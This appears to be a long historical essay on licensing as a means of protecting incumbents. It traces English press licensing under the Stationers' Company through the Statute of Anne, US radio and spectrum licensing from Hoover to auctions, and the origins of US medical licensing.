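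The charter of 4 May 1557 barred anyone from printing for sale in England unless he belonged to the Stationers' Company or held a special grant from the Crown. Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557*, points out that this was unusual, because London custom normally let a member of one guild work in another's trade. Under rules the Company later made itself, a member needed permission from its wardens to print a title and had to enter that permission in the Company's register. The entry gave him the sole right to the title, with no time limit. In December 1557 the wardens fined Robert Caley four shillings for printing a book without their permission.

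The wardens' permission protected one publisher from another, but it did not guarantee that the government would approve of the book. The wardens licensed *A Sack Full of News* shortly before Mary's Privy Council condemned it as a "lewd play".

Historians read the charter in two ways. Some, like Harry Ransom, accept the purpose stated in its preamble, which was to remedy the problem of "seditious and heretical books". On this view, Mary gave the Stationers a monopoly in return for policing the press. The Stationers' Company itself now gives a similar account. Others, including John Feather and Cyndia Clegg, see an ordinary grant of privileges that the guild had sought for its own benefit. They can point out that within about a year Mary had to issue another proclamation against heretical books, some of them printed secretly in England. In 1559 the Protestant Elizabeth also confirmed the charter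 almost unchanged, including its promise to defend Catholic doctrine, which she would hardly have done if she had thought of it mainly as a tool of censorship.

The second reading better explains who started the process, since the guild had asked an earlier king for a charter fifteen years before. Mary's fear of Protestant books may still explain why she granted the charter when he had not.

### The revolt of the unprivileged printers

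Membership of the Company gave a printer the right to work, but Elizabeth's grants to favoured subjects often left him little worth printing. In 1577, according to Deazley, no more than ten stationers controlled the most lucrative titles, which included Bibles, law books, almanacs, Latin schoolbooks and the children's ABC. The printers who complained that August put the number harmed at about 175. One of the later grants went to Francis Flower, a gentleman with no connection to the trade, who leased out his sole right to the Latin grammar for £100 a year, a clear example of what economists call rent.

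John Wolfe, who had learned printing in London, Germany and Italy, led the attack on these monopolies in the early 1580s. His group targeted the most profitable protected books, including the ABC and the catechism, which belonged to John Day. The authorities imprisoned Wolfe in 1582 for asserting that anyone could print any lawful book, regardless of the queen's commands. A pirated catechism threatened Day's income but taught the same doctrine as his edition.

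In July 1583 a commission of the Privy Council upheld the grants but obtained some concessions for poorer printers. Wolfe admitted his error and in return received membership of the Company and a share in Day's grant. Other printers continued to oppose the grants. When Flower sued Robert Bourne, Bourne replied in February 1586 that the grants left men like him little to print except "ballettes and toyes", and that they raised prices and lowered quality. He asked for a common-law trial of their legality but never got one.

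The Company had meanwhile prepared its own campaign. In October 1584 it allowed its wardens to spend money to obtain an Act of Parliament or some other legal authority. The petition of 4 May 1586, with its warning about letting every man print, came three months after Bourne's answer. It also included the economic argument that the first printer of a book pays the author and bears other costs, while a later printer gets the text free and can undercut him, so without protection nobody would print anything new. Modern copyright rests on similar reasoning, which gives little support to a permanent monopoly on printing the alphabet.

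In 1557 the language about heresy appeared in the Crown's preamble. According to Deazley, the petition of 1586 was the first in which the leading Stationers presented themselves as guardians of the press.

The government already believed, without prompting from the Stationers, that books could be dangerous. Elizabeth issued seven of her eleven proclamations against objectionable works between 1570 and 1583. The lawyer William Lambarde, commissioned in 1577 to draft a new law, proposed a board of twelve churchmen, lawyers and others to license texts. Archbishop Whitgift wanted to license them himself, together with the Bishop of London. The Star Chamber decree of June 1586 gave Whitgift the licensing power he had asked for and gave the Stationers much of what they wanted on presses.

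Besides the registration of presses and the halt to new ones, the decree confined printing to London, Oxford and Cambridge and limited the number of apprentices. The Company's wardens could now seize presses and type used for illegal printing and have them melted, "sawed in peeces" or battered at a forge before returning them to their owner. The decree also made it an offence to break the Company's own rules, for example by printing a harmless schoolbook that another Stationer had registered first. That clause did nothing against heresy, and it is among the clearest signs of the Company's influence.

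### Twenty named printers

The Star Chamber issued a longer decree in July 1637, which Rushworth reprints in *The Star Chamber on printing, 1637*. The decree named twenty master printers who could keep a press, besides the king's printers and those of the universities. When one of the twenty died or lost his place, the archbishop or the bishop, with six other church commissioners, could choose a successor.

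| Rule in the 1637 decree | How it might have stopped dangerous books | What it did for established firms |
|---|---|---|
| An official reads each text before printing and keeps a copy | He can refuse it, and can detect later changes | Little |
| Only twenty master printers | Officials have fewer presses to watch | Newcomers must wait for a vacancy |
| Each printer gives a £300 bond | He loses money if he prints an unlicensed book | Poorer rivals may be unable to find backers |
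| Makers of presses and type tell the Company who ordered them | The Company can trace secret presses | It learns of new competitors early |
| No imports of books in English | Critics cannot print abroad and ship the books home | Foreign printers lose the English market |
| No imports of titles that the Company or its members own | None | Owners keep their monopoly |

The historian Blagden had no doubt that the Stationers' Company promoted the 1637 Star Chamber decree for its members' benefit, and that the government agreed because it expected better protection against hostile religious books. Joseph Loewenstein, another historian of the book trade, found that all but two of the new provisions served the London monopolies. Deazley's *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1637* (2008) reports both judgements and describes the decree as the high point of the Company's power.

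One article of the decree attributes much secret printing to a lack of work for journeymen, trained printers who worked for wages, and orders master printers to employ them. The limit of twenty printing houses made official presses easier to watch, but it left journeymen almost no prospect of lawfully opening their own, which gave them a reason to run unofficial presses.

### The same offer to a new government

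Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in July 1641, and the decree lapsed. Journeymen opened shops, rivals copied one another's titles, and entries in the Company's register dwindled. In April 1643, while Parliament was at war with the king, the Company published *The Humble Remonstrance*, a petition asking Parliament to restore control of printing. Mendle (1995), in *De facto freedom, de facto authority*, identifies its writer as Henry Parker, a pamphleteer on Parliament's side.

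In the *Remonstrance*, the Stationers promised to hunt down illegal printing better than anyone else could. They argued that competition made printers poor and that poverty made them print forbidden books, just as cattle break out of an overcrowded field when the pasture fails. They also denied that their rights over titles were a monopoly like those on other goods, since everyone needed food and clothes but many books were rarities useful to very few people. They added that secure ownership would make books more plentiful and cheaper, encourage authors, and support the widows and orphans who lived on inherited titles. Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on the Humble Remonstrance of the Company of Stationers 1643*, thinks the offer to suppress harmful books probably did most to persuade Parliament.

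Parliament passed its ordinance on 14 June 1643, about two months later. Every book now needed approval from a licenser appointed by Parliament and an entry in the Company's register. The Company's officers could search for unlicensed presses and for pirated copies of members' books, and could break open doors if anyone resisted. According to the preamble, reprinted in British History Online's *An Ordinance for the Regulating of Printing* (1911), some printers had taken revenge on Stationers who informed on them by pirating their books. Protecting the informers' titles was therefore partly a way to keep them informing, which linked the monopoly to enforcement. But this would have justified protecting only the Stationers who helped, for as long as they helped.

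The Company had now worked with a Catholic queen, a Protestant queen, the Stuart kings and a Parliament at war with one of them. Each government considered different books dangerous, but the Company's commercial requests changed much less.

After the monarchy returned in 1660, a group of printers made the same kind of offer as the Stationers. They resented the booksellers' power within the Company and petitioned Charles II for a separate company of their own, which they called "the only means of preventing the printing of seditious and heretical books". Their petition failed. The Licensing Act of 1662 largely revived the decree of 1637, including the cap of twenty printing houses in London, but it added York to the places where printing was allowed and softened the penalties.

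The Company lost some of its role in enforcement. Under the Act it shared the power of search with the king's messengers, and in 1663 Charles appointed Roger L'Estrange, a royalist pamphleteer, to oversee the press. L'Estrange had won the post with a tract that argued the Stationers could not be trusted to control the press. According to Deazley's *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (2008), his relations with them were poor throughout his long tenure.

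### Did licensing suppress dangerous books?

Officials licensed very few books in the early decades. Elizabeth appointed a church commission to license texts in 1559, but the bibliographer W. W. Greg found only about fifty official licences among the 1,600 titles entered in the Company's register between 1557 and 1571. Clegg similarly found that church officials had authorised 3 per cent of entries in the 1560s and 7 per cent in the 1570s, but 42 per cent in the 1580s.

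The 1586 decree probably caused much of that jump, because in 1585 officials had authorised only 13 per cent of entries. But Clegg estimates that publishers registered fewer than 60 per cent of the books printed in the 1580s. If the unregistered books also lacked official approval, officials approved no more than about a quarter of all books.

These figures make the system look weaker than it was, because publishers did not choose at random which books to submit. In the 1560s, 72 per cent of the books that church officials authorised dealt with religion or politics. Stationers seem to have thought they needed approval only for books on sensitive subjects and for foreign works, so officials saw a larger share of the risky books than the overall rate implies. But a publisher who knew a bishop would refuse a book had good reason not to submit it.

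The Marprelate tracts, which mocked the bishops, came out in 1588, two years after the decree. Sedley (2013), in *After Leveson*, notes that the authorities executed one of the authors, John Penry, for publishing them. Licensing had failed to stop the tracts, so the government relied on punishment, as it usually did. Elizabeth's parliaments passed eleven statutes on treason and sedition, and Clegg shows that the government dealt with most of the texts it censored through royal proclamations aimed at specific works. Licensing may have discouraged some authors from writing at all, an effect that can't be measured by counting books.

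The cap on the number of presses also worked badly. Nipps (2014) reports in *Cum privilegio* that London may have had as many as three times the permitted twenty presses in the years just after the 1662 Act. Far more unregistered titles than registered ones reached the market.

The petitioners of 1586 had promised that "knowne men" would not print sedition. By 1643 Parliament was complaining that members of the Company were among the offenders, and L'Estrange later made the same charge. Men became members by serving an apprenticeship or buying their way into the trade, which was no guarantee that they would turn down an illegal pamphlet when it offered a better profit than a legal one.

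Two interruptions in licensing offer a rough test of its effect. During the first, from 1641 to 1643, pamphlets multiplied. Mendle describes a lively and vulgar popular journalism produced by hawkers, undisciplined Stationers and young writers who had dropped out of Cambridge. But the quarrel between king and Parliament had both destroyed the old controls and given people a lot to write about, so the end of licensing can't account for all of the increase. Mendle finds that the ordinance of 1643 was only partly successful, which suggests that by then the political conflict mattered more than formal rules.

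The second interruption began in 1679, when Parliament let the Licensing Act lapse during another political crisis, over whether King Charles's Catholic brother James should inherit the throne. The Crown kept other powers, and in May 1680 Charles issued a proclamation suppressing all unlicensed newsbooks. He gave the Stationers a new charter in 1684, a story of "political intrigue and manipulation", according to The Stationers' Company (2021). In May 1685, before Parliament had revived the Act, James, now king, claimed command of the press as a right of the Crown. An order in the National Library of Scotland shows that the Company's clerk was then to register books only under the old licensing rules. Neither interruption shows clearly what an unlicensed press would do in calmer times, because the first came with a breakdown of government and in the second the government replaced the Act with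 its own orders.

### Milton's case and Locke's

John Milton attacked the ordinance of 1643 in *Areopagitica* (1644), but Parliament kept it. He thought the ordinance barely different from the Star Chamber's decree. He argued that people come to know truth by testing it against error, so a censor who removes bad arguments also weakens good ones. He doubted that learned men would accept the tedious job of licenser or that ignorant men could do it well. He was willing to punish harmful books after publication. He also suspected that booksellers with monopolies to protect had helped to bring the ordinance about.

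The philosopher John Locke had more effect fifty years later, with an argument mostly about trade. In January 1693 he asked his friend Edward Clarke, a member of Parliament, to look after "Book buyers" as well as booksellers. Parliament renewed the Act that March, but only for two years. Eleven members of the House of Lords protested that the Act left learning at the mercy of a "mercenary, and, perhaps ignorant, Licenser" and created monopolies.

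In 1694 Locke wrote Clarke a memorandum that went through the Act's provisions, which Willinsky quotes at length in *When the Law Advances Access to Learning* (2017). Locke compared prior licensing to "gagging a man for fear he should talk heresy or sedition". He would have replaced the licence with a disclosure duty and liability after publication. Every book would carry the name of its printer or bookseller, who would answer for anything illegal in it unless he could produce the author.

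Locke then turned to the Company's monopoly over the Latin classics. He wrote that its editions were "scandalously" printed and expensive, and that it used its rights to keep better ones out of the country. For example, the Company seized imported copies of a fine foreign edition of Cicero, with new corrections by the scholar Gronovius, and held them for a good while. The booksellers then asked 6s. 8d. for each book. Locke asked how restricting the classics helped to prevent seditious pamphlets, the declared purpose of the Act. Cicero's works were not a plausible threat to the English state in 1694, so this part of the law protected only the Stationers.

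He thought it absurd that anyone alive could own the works of authors who had died before printing existed. He would allow a right in living authors' works for perhaps fifty or seventy years from the author's death or from first publication. He also objected to the Act's searches of private houses, and called the law an invasion of the subject's "trade, liberty, and property".

### Why the Commons let the Act lapse

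A committee recommended another renewal in January 1695, but on 11 February the House of Commons rejected it without a formal vote. The Lords tried to restore the Act. Clarke then took them a list of the Commons' objections, much of which followed Locke's memorandum. The Commons said that the Act had "in no wise answered the end for which it was made" and that the ordinary courts could punish treasonable and seditious books. Most of the other objections concerned the restraint of trade, the Stationers' abuse of their position and their monopoly over the classics. One complaint was that imported books could rot while awaiting official inspection. The Lords gave way on 18 April, and the Act expired on 3 May.

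The historian J. P. Kenyon concluded that the Commons acted because of problems with the Company's control over the trade, not from any "abstract love of freedom". The events of that spring support him. On the day it rejected the old Act, the House ordered a new printing bill, which Clarke helped prepare. The bill would have kept licensing for books on religion, law, history and affairs of state, but ended it for those on science, philosophy and the arts. It gave the Stationers no protection for their titles.

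The Company called an emergency meeting four days later and agreed to petition against the bill, warning that many widows and others would be "utterly ruined". The Court and the bishops also objected that the bill did not secure property. Clarke and his ally John Freke told Locke that the bishops had objected because they thought property "a very popular word, which Licensor is not". The bill never left committee, mainly because it did not protect property in books, according to Deazley's *Commentary on Locke's Second Treatise on Government (1690)* (2008).

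The Stationers' Company had spent more than a century telling governments that the country needed licensing to stop sedition. But when Parliament considered a licensing bill without the Company's monopoly, the Company opposed it, and so helped to end press licensing in England. Its opposition is unusually good evidence that it had wanted licensing mainly to protect its monopoly.

### What took its place

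The Act had confined printing to London, York and the two universities. Once it expired, a printer could lawfully open a shop in any town. Printers produced many pirated books and cheap pamphlets, and the statesman Sir William Trumbull complained that London "swarmes" with seditious ones. The first daily newspaper followed, and by 1709 London had as many as eighteen newspapers. Some of what the licensers had feared did become more common, but the government survived and found other ways to act against the publications that worried it most.

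In May 1695 the Lords Justices, who were governing while the king was abroad, declared that the ordinary courts could still punish seditious libel, the crime of publishing attacks on the government. Ministers issued warrants to arrest suspects, and Parliament could punish printers who reported its debates. Officials seldom used these powers over the next fifteen years unless Parliament pressed them or a publication was especially hostile. Members of Parliament and others tried twelve times in ten years to bring back some form of regulation by statute, but succeeded only once, with a law against blasphemy. The threat of prosecution could still ruin a printer, but officials now had to act after publication, a change that anticipated the modern legal rule against prior restraint.

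The Stamp Act of 1712 taxed newspapers and pamphlets. A publisher who failed to pay the tax on a pamphlet lost his exclusive right to it, so anyone could reprint it. The tax burdened cheap publications, but officials could not use it to stop a particular text from being published.

With licensing discredited, the Stationers still wanted protection for their titles, so they began to argue that learning and authors needed it. In December 1709 a group of influential stationers petitioned the Commons against unauthorised reprints. The first draft of the bill treated books as ordinary property, with no time limit. Parliament rewrote the bill, and the Statute of Anne, which became law in April 1710, gave the owners of existing books 21 years of exclusive rights. New books received 14 years, and a further 14 if the author was still alive.

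For the first time since 1557, anyone could own the right to print a book, whether or not he belonged to the Company. An owner still had to register the title with the Company, but Parliament provided an alternative if the clerk refused. Parliament also allowed free imports of books in Latin, Greek and other foreign languages, as Locke had wanted. It let officials reduce unreasonable prices until it repealed that power in 1735.

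Feather thinks that the Statute of Anne preserved the dominance of a few London firms. Deazley's *Commentary on the Statute of Anne 1710* (2008) disagrees, arguing that the limits on time, prices and membership all worked against the established booksellers. The statute addressed the best economic argument from 1586, that someone must pay for a book's first printing, without restricting who could own a press. Despite the time limits, the booksellers went on treating some of their old titles as permanent property until 1774, when the House of Lords ruled against them in *Donaldson v Becket*.

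## Did radio need federal licences, and whom did they favour?

Unlike printing presses, radio stations can interfere with one another. Each station transmits on a frequency, the rate at which its radio waves vibrate, and a receiver tunes to that frequency to pick up the station. If two nearby stations use the same frequency, or frequencies too close together, listeners hear both at once or just noise. In the late 1920s, American regulators spaced channels 10 kilohertz apart, which gave them 96 channels between 550 and 1,500 kilohertz. Distant stations could share a channel, though a signal too weak for good listening can still interfere with another station's reception.

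Somebody therefore has to keep stations from interfering with each other, but the same person need not decide who runs them. Herbert Hoover, who regulated early American radio as Secretary of Commerce, said that radio needed "a traffic policeman in the ether", but that choosing who could use the channels was too large a power for any single official.

### Licences that officials could not refuse

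Congress passed the Radio Act of 1912 before broadcasting began, when operators used radio to send messages from one point to another. The Act required the Secretary of Commerce to license private operators. The licences were free and gave nobody exclusive use of a frequency. Regular broadcasting began in Pittsburgh in November 1920, and there were 576 stations by the end of 1922 (Hazlett 1990, *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*).

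The government caused some of the early interference by at first putting nearly all these stations on a single frequency and leaving them to take turns. Hoover then began refusing licences. In *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co.* (1923), a federal appeals court ruled that he had no power to refuse them, although he could choose a station's frequency and hours to reduce interference. A licence under the Act was therefore closer to a registration.

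Hoover responded by opening about 70 channels and giving the clearest ones to large broadcasters. When those channels filled up, he stopped granting licences despite the ruling. A newcomer could still buy an existing station, and the department would usually transfer the licence. The *Chicago Tribune* bought a station for $50,000 in 1924. The Chicago Federation of Labor applied for a free licence instead, and in January 1926 the department told it that no frequencies were left. A witness told Congress that buying a station would have cost the unions $250,000. Later that year the telephone company AT&T sold a New York station to the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) for $1 million. Of that, $800,000 was for the channel, which the government had given away, and $200,000 was for equipment.

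Hoover held a conference with the industry each year from 1922 to 1925. In 1925 the broadcasters asked him to issue no more licences, to stop making stations share time and to leave them on their existing frequencies. They voted down a proposal to extend the band to 2,000 kilohertz, which would have increased the number of channels by about half. The new National Association of Broadcasters also wanted the law to license stations according to the needs of the public, with "due consideration" for existing stations. Hazlett points out that interference was not a serious problem at the time, so these requests make more sense as protection against competitors.

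### Seven months of open entry

Hoover's system collapsed in 1926. The Zenith Radio Corporation had moved its Chicago station to a frequency the department had not assigned it, and in April a federal court ruled that Hoover could not dictate frequencies or hours either. He could have appealed, since the *Intercity* ruling had said that he could choose frequencies. Instead he asked the acting attorney general for an opinion, which went against him on 8 July. Anyone could now get a licence and broadcast on any frequency, at any hour and at any power. By December, according to one magazine, about 75 new stations had opened and a similar number had changed frequency.

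Hazlett suspects that Hoover let this happen to get a new law. Hoover had wanted one for years and had said he would welcome a test case. After the ruling he refused to organise a voluntary truce, though nearly all the broadcasters urged him to. In his memoirs he complained that "the very success of the voluntary system" had made Congress see no need to act. This is good evidence that Hoover saw that the confusion could be useful, but it doesn't prove that he planned it.

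Meanwhile, courts had begun to deal with interference. The *Chicago Tribune*'s station, WGN, broadcast at 990 kilohertz. In September 1926 another Chicago station moved to a nearby frequency, and WGN sued in an Illinois court. The defendant, which did not claim a right to interfere, argued that a gap of 40 kilohertz was enough and that any remaining noise was the fault of listeners' cheap receivers.

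In *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station*, Judge Francis Wilson sided with WGN that November. He compared its frequency to a trade name, which a business can come to own by making it known to customers, and to rights over a stream's water. He found that WGN had the better right because it had spent money building an audience there first, and he ordered the other station to stay at least 50 kilohertz away. The law journal note *Comment on Recent Decisions* reported a separate case in which a federal court held that it could enforce a time-sharing condition in a radio licence.

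Hazlett believes that such rulings could have solved the interference problem without the federal government choosing who could broadcast. They might have, and Hoover's first-come, first-served system had worked fairly well for three years. But *Oak Leaves* was a temporary order from one state trial court, and radio signals cross state lines. A national rule would have needed many more cases, or an Act of Congress that only confirmed the principle.

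In December 1926 Congress resolved that nobody could own a frequency and that every licensee must sign away any claim to one. On 23 February 1927 President Coolidge signed the Radio Act, which created a Federal Radio Commission of five members. The commission could grant a licence only if doing so served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity".

### What the commission did

The commission restored order largely by returning stations to the frequencies Hoover's department had assigned them. That removed most of the new interference without anyone having to judge a station's programmes.

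The commission also had to decide how many stations to allow. A trade journal called for it to remove about 400, more than half of the total. In April 1927 the commission refused to widen the band, saying this would inconvenience listeners, who would need new receivers to hear the added channels. Hazlett objects that listeners could have kept hearing the old stations on their old sets. In July the commission declined to renew 83 licences.

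In May 1928, under General Order 32, the Federal Radio Commission told 164 more stations to show why they deserved to keep their licences. In August, General Order 40 rearranged the whole band. It set aside 40 of the 96 channels for powerful stations that would each have a channel to themselves at night, and most other stations had to share the rest. Congress caused some of this upheaval. Southern members had complained that their region had too few stations, and a law of March 1928 required the commission to divide licences fairly among five regions.

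The commission favoured stations with good equipment, enough money and continuous service. When two stations had otherwise equal claims, it preferred the one with the longer record. These criteria were somewhat related to good reception, but they also suited established commercial stations. The commission allowed some large stations, mostly affiliated with networks, to broadcast at up to 50,000 watts, ten times the previous maximum.

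Universities, unions, churches and cities did much worse. In a later article, *Herbert Hoover's Radio Malware Turns 90*, Hazlett writes that about 200 stations, nearly a third of the total, were forced off the air, and that most were non-profit. The commission regarded stations with a point of view as "propaganda stations". Hazlett's examples are WCFL, which belonged to the Chicago Federation of Labor, and WEVD in New York, named in honour of the socialist Eugene V. Debs. He writes that the commission "crushed" such stations, but both survived for decades.

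The number of educational stations fell by 56 per cent, from 98 in 1927 to 43 in 1933. Their share of all stations fell from about 13 per cent to about 7 per cent, which implies that the total number of stations fell by only about a fifth. The commission gave almost all the educational stations part-time hours, and many then closed because they were losing money. But the decline had begun before the commission existed. By the end of 1924, 151 colleges and universities had obtained licences, which means that many had already given up by 1927.

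### A mistake, a bargain or a fear of monopoly?

In a 1959 article, the economist Ronald Coase argued that Congress had made a mistake. The usual argument for licensing, which the Supreme Court had endorsed in 1943, was that there are too few frequencies for everyone who wants one, so the government must choose who gets them. Coase answered that land, labour and capital are scarce too. If one person tried to grow wheat on a field while another parked cars on it, the result would be chaos, and the law prevents this by letting somebody own the field. The government could likewise define rights to frequencies and sell them to the highest bidders.

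The Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (2023) quotes Ronald Coase, who saw no reason why officials, rather than prices, should decide whether a frequency went to the police, a taxi firm or a film company that wanted to keep in touch with its stars. He also thought that owners could settle many conflicts by trading. Hazlett, Porter and Smith (2011), in *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase*, explain that a station suffering interference could pay its neighbour to reduce its power or move, if a clear signal was worth more to the station than the change would cost the neighbour. According to Coase, regulators had confused how people should use the airwaves with who should get to use them.

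Coase's economics has held up better than his belief that nobody had seriously considered using prices. Officials told senators in 1926 that stations were buying and selling channels, and Senator James Couzens objected that whoever bought the equipment would control the frequency. *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (Hazlett 1998) lists later proposals to charge for licences. The commission drew up a schedule of fees in 1929, and the House of Representatives passed a bill for fees in 1932.

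Hazlett describes the Radio Act as a bargain in which established broadcasters got free channels and protection from newcomers, and politicians got influence over a powerful new medium. A property rule like the one in *Oak Leaves* would have protected existing stations from interference, but would also have let newcomers claim unused frequencies. Federal licensing could keep those frequencies closed. Who drafted a rule is one of the better signs of capture, and Senator Clarence Dill, who wrote the Act, recalled that commercial broadcasters had been the first to suggest the public-interest test.

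In *Radio Regulation Revisited* (2003), David Moss and Michael Fein think that Congress had a more public-spirited reason. They found that members repeatedly warned of a few companies controlling public opinion. Representative Luther Johnson of Texas argued that if a trust bought every newspaper, its opponents could start new ones, but they could not start new radio stations if it bought the limited number available. A market in frequencies might prevent interference and still leave one company in charge of what Americans heard. Moss and Fein compare such a market to one in votes, which would give votes to those who valued them most but ruin the election.

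The broadcasters did not get everything they wanted, which helps in judging between these accounts.

| What leading broadcasters wanted | What they got |
|---|---|
| No wider band | The commission refused to widen it |
| Fewer stations | About 200 closed, half the number the trade journal had proposed |
| No more sharing of time | Many large stations had full-time channels, while educational stations had to share |
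| Control by Hoover's department | Congress created a separate commission, though Hoover influenced the first appointments |
| Permanent ownership of their frequencies | Congress made them sign away any claim, and their licences were short |

Congress also banned foreigners from holding licences. Moss and Fein observe that this could only reduce the number of potential buyers for a station, so it is hard to explain as a favour to station owners. Other clauses in the Act are consistent with a fear of private control. They allowed the commission to revoke the licence of a broadcaster that broke the antitrust laws and, with AT&T in mind, prohibited common ownership of radio and wire systems.

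Hazlett can explain some of the losses in the table as the politicians' share of the bargain. But that makes his theory hard to refute, because he can attribute the broadcasters' gains to their own influence and their losses to Congress's. He also argues that the *Oak Leaves* ruling spurred Congress to act before private ownership became established. The economist Charlotte Twight, whom Moss and Fein cite, objects that Congress had begun moving towards a law months before the ruling.

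Moss and Fein have more difficulty explaining why the broadcast band was not widened. If the problem was that too few people could broadcast, the obvious remedy was to open more channels. Engineers already knew that much higher frequencies were usable, European countries gave radio a larger band for fewer stations, and an association of Indiana listeners asked for a study of the possibility. It was the commission that refused, and Congress may not have expected it to. But in 1934, after seeing seven years of results, Congress re-enacted the whole Radio Act and gave the same powers to a successor, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

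In *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (2014), a sequel to his 1990 article of the same main title, Hazlett uses this to test all three theories and concludes that only his own passes. It certainly counts against the idea of an innocent mistake. It is weaker evidence against Moss and Fein, who accept that regulators favoured commercial stations from the beginning. They suggest that regulators may have thought bland commercial networks less likely to tyrannise the airwaves than stations promoting a cause.

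The evidence of capture is therefore stronger for what the commission did than for why Congress created it. Congress could also have dealt with its fear more directly by limiting how many stations one company could own, and could have combined that limit with sales of licences.

### What happened to newcomers

Once the commission controlled the airwaves, people with new technologies needed its permission as well. Edwin Armstrong, an engineer at Columbia University, developed FM radio in the early 1930s. It sounded much better than AM, but he had to wait several years for frequencies. FM stations then opened, and people in the north-eastern United States bought about 500,000 receivers.

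In 1945 the FCC moved FM from around 45 megahertz to around 100 megahertz, which made existing FM receivers useless. The FCC said sunspots would cause interference on the old band. Armstrong disputed this with a great deal of evidence, and Hazlett, speaking at a Cato Institute forum in 2018, called the decision political. The new band had room for more stations, but FM had lost its audience and had to start again. It did not get a fair chance to compete until the 1960s, when it quickly began to overtake AM.

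Television newcomers also had to wait. In September 1948 the FCC stopped approving new stations because it had placed some of the existing ones too close together. It expected the freeze to last about six months, but the freeze lasted until April 1952. The technical problem was real, but the delay helped the 108 stations that already had permission, which could carry on, often with little or no local competition. When the freeze ended, the FCC placed many of the newcomers on ultra-high-frequency (UHF) channels, which most existing television sets could not receive.

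A generation later, licences for the older, very-high-frequency (VHF) channels were still worth far more than those for ultra-high-frequency (UHF) channels. Estimates for 1975 by the economist Harvey Levin, which Hazlett converts into 1985 dollars, put the yearly rent from licences at $847 million for 492 VHF stations, or about $1.7 million each. The 177 UHF stations earned about $63,000 each. Levin attributed about 80 per cent of the VHF stations' profits to their licences.

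Cable television should have weakened the case for these restrictions, since it carries extra channels without using the airwaves. But the FCC restricted cable to protect broadcasters. Benjamin (2002) argues that scarcity can't justify government actions that make the scarcity worse, and the same objection applies to the narrow AM band of 1927.

The delay to mobile telephones was probably the most expensive. The FCC set frequencies aside in 1970, and an engineer made the first cellular call in the early 1970s. According to a study that Ajit Pai, then the FCC's chairman, cited at the Cato forum, companies could have had working systems in 1973, but the FCC's procedures delayed them by 10 to 15 years. The economists Jeffrey Rohlfs, Charles Jackson and Tracey Kelley estimated in 1991 that the delay had cost the United States about $86 billion. Any such estimate depends heavily on how many people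 would have bought the bulky, expensive telephones of the 1970s. Pai said that some of those who pressed the FCC to hold back saw cellular as a competitive threat.

### From hearings to auctions

For more than fifty years, the FCC chose between rival applicants at hearings, where each tried to show that it would serve the public best. Pai repeated a story from Hazlett's book about a staff member in the 1960s who had to write the justification for one award and asked the chairman for the reasons. The chairman replied, "You'll think of some." In another case the commission changed its mind, and the staff reworked their document of more than 100 pages to praise the new winner.

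When Coase proposed auctioning licences to the FCC, the first question was whether he was joking. The broadcasters' association later argued that they received free channels in return for serving the public, and that charging them would break that arrangement. But the government could auction licences that included specific duties, such as broadcasting news. Hazlett thinks politicians preferred vague duties because a broadcaster who might lose a free licence would be careful not to offend them.

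The FCC had more than 1,400 cellular telephone licences to award, too many to decide by hearings. In 1981 Congress allowed it to hold lotteries but still refused to allow auctions. Nearly 400,000 applications arrived, many from companies that existed only on paper and used engineering plans supplied by specialist firms. Hazlett estimates that applicants wasted between $500 million and $1 billion on these applications, the kind of loss Tullock had described. Winners could sell their licences and keep the proceeds, so the market still decided who ran the telephone networks.

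Congress authorised licence auctions in 1993. The first, in July 1994, sold ten paging licences for $617 million, and by 2017 the government had raised about $115 billion. But Congress left traditional radio and television out of the 1993 scheme and did not make existing licence holders bid to renew. Some later auctions offered small businesses easy credit to help them compete with larger firms, but several winners went bankrupt before they paid.

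An auction decides who gets a licence, but not how many licences there should be. If the government releases too few frequencies, bidders pay more for them and the public pays more for telephone calls. Hazlett and colleagues argue that auctions may even have made this problem worse. They want licences that let holders choose their own technology and trade frequencies freely, so the government no longer has to approve each new use.

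Many mobile networks now have licences of roughly this kind. The network manages interference among its own customers, and has a reason to do it well because they can leave. Apple therefore didn't need its own frequencies to launch the iPhone in 2007. It could choose among several networks that wanted its business, whereas Armstrong had spent years persuading a commission to make room for FM.

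## Who won professional licensing laws, and do the laws raise quality?

The usual case for licensing doctors and barbers is that customers can't tell a good practitioner from a bad one, not that practitioners interfere with one another as radio stations do. For most of the nineteenth century, American states left customers to judge for themselves. Wright (2025), in *Occupational Liberty and Licensing before the US Civil War*, surveyed 15,000 statutes and found licensing in the modern sense for only three occupations: doctors, lawyers and ship pilots. Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025), in *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, estimate that licensing rules covered about 5 per cent of the workforce in 1950 and cover more than 20 per cent today.

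### Doctors, diplomas and the Flexner Report

The American Medical Association (AMA) and its local branches lobbied state legislatures to license doctors, with a lot of success. The Regulatory Transparency Project's *Promoting a More Adaptable Physician Pipeline* counts more than 400 state laws on medical practice between 1875 and 1915.

West Virginia's law required a doctor to have a diploma from a reputable medical college, to have practised in the state for ten years, or to pass an examination. Frank Dent had practised for only about six years. His diploma came from a Cincinnati college that taught "eclectic" medicine, a rival tradition that relied heavily on herbal remedies, and the state board of health rejected the diploma. Dent kept treating patients, and a court convicted him.

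The Supreme Court upheld Dent's conviction in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889), confirming the states' power to license physicians. Justice Stephen Field reasoned that anyone may need a doctor but few people can judge a doctor's skill, so patients have to rely on the licence. Akerlof made a similar argument about hidden quality in 1970. But the case also shows how a test of quality can shut out competitors. The board had rejected Dent, who came from a competing school of medicine, while the law exempted anyone with ten years' practice from showing any medical knowledge.

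The Carnegie Foundation paid for the educator Abraham Flexner's 1910 report on medical schools, which was especially harsh about those run for profit. Schmick (2022), in *The Effect of Flexner-Era Medical School Closures on Physician Geographic Distribution*, notes that Flexner recommended closing all but 28 American schools. Closures and mergers reduced the number of schools by 40 per cent between 1905 and 1915. The decline began before Flexner's report, so he was not solely responsible. The American Medical Association had already been inspecting schools, and states were beginning to require two years of college followed by a four-year medical degree for a licence, which students could not get if their school fell short of those requirements.

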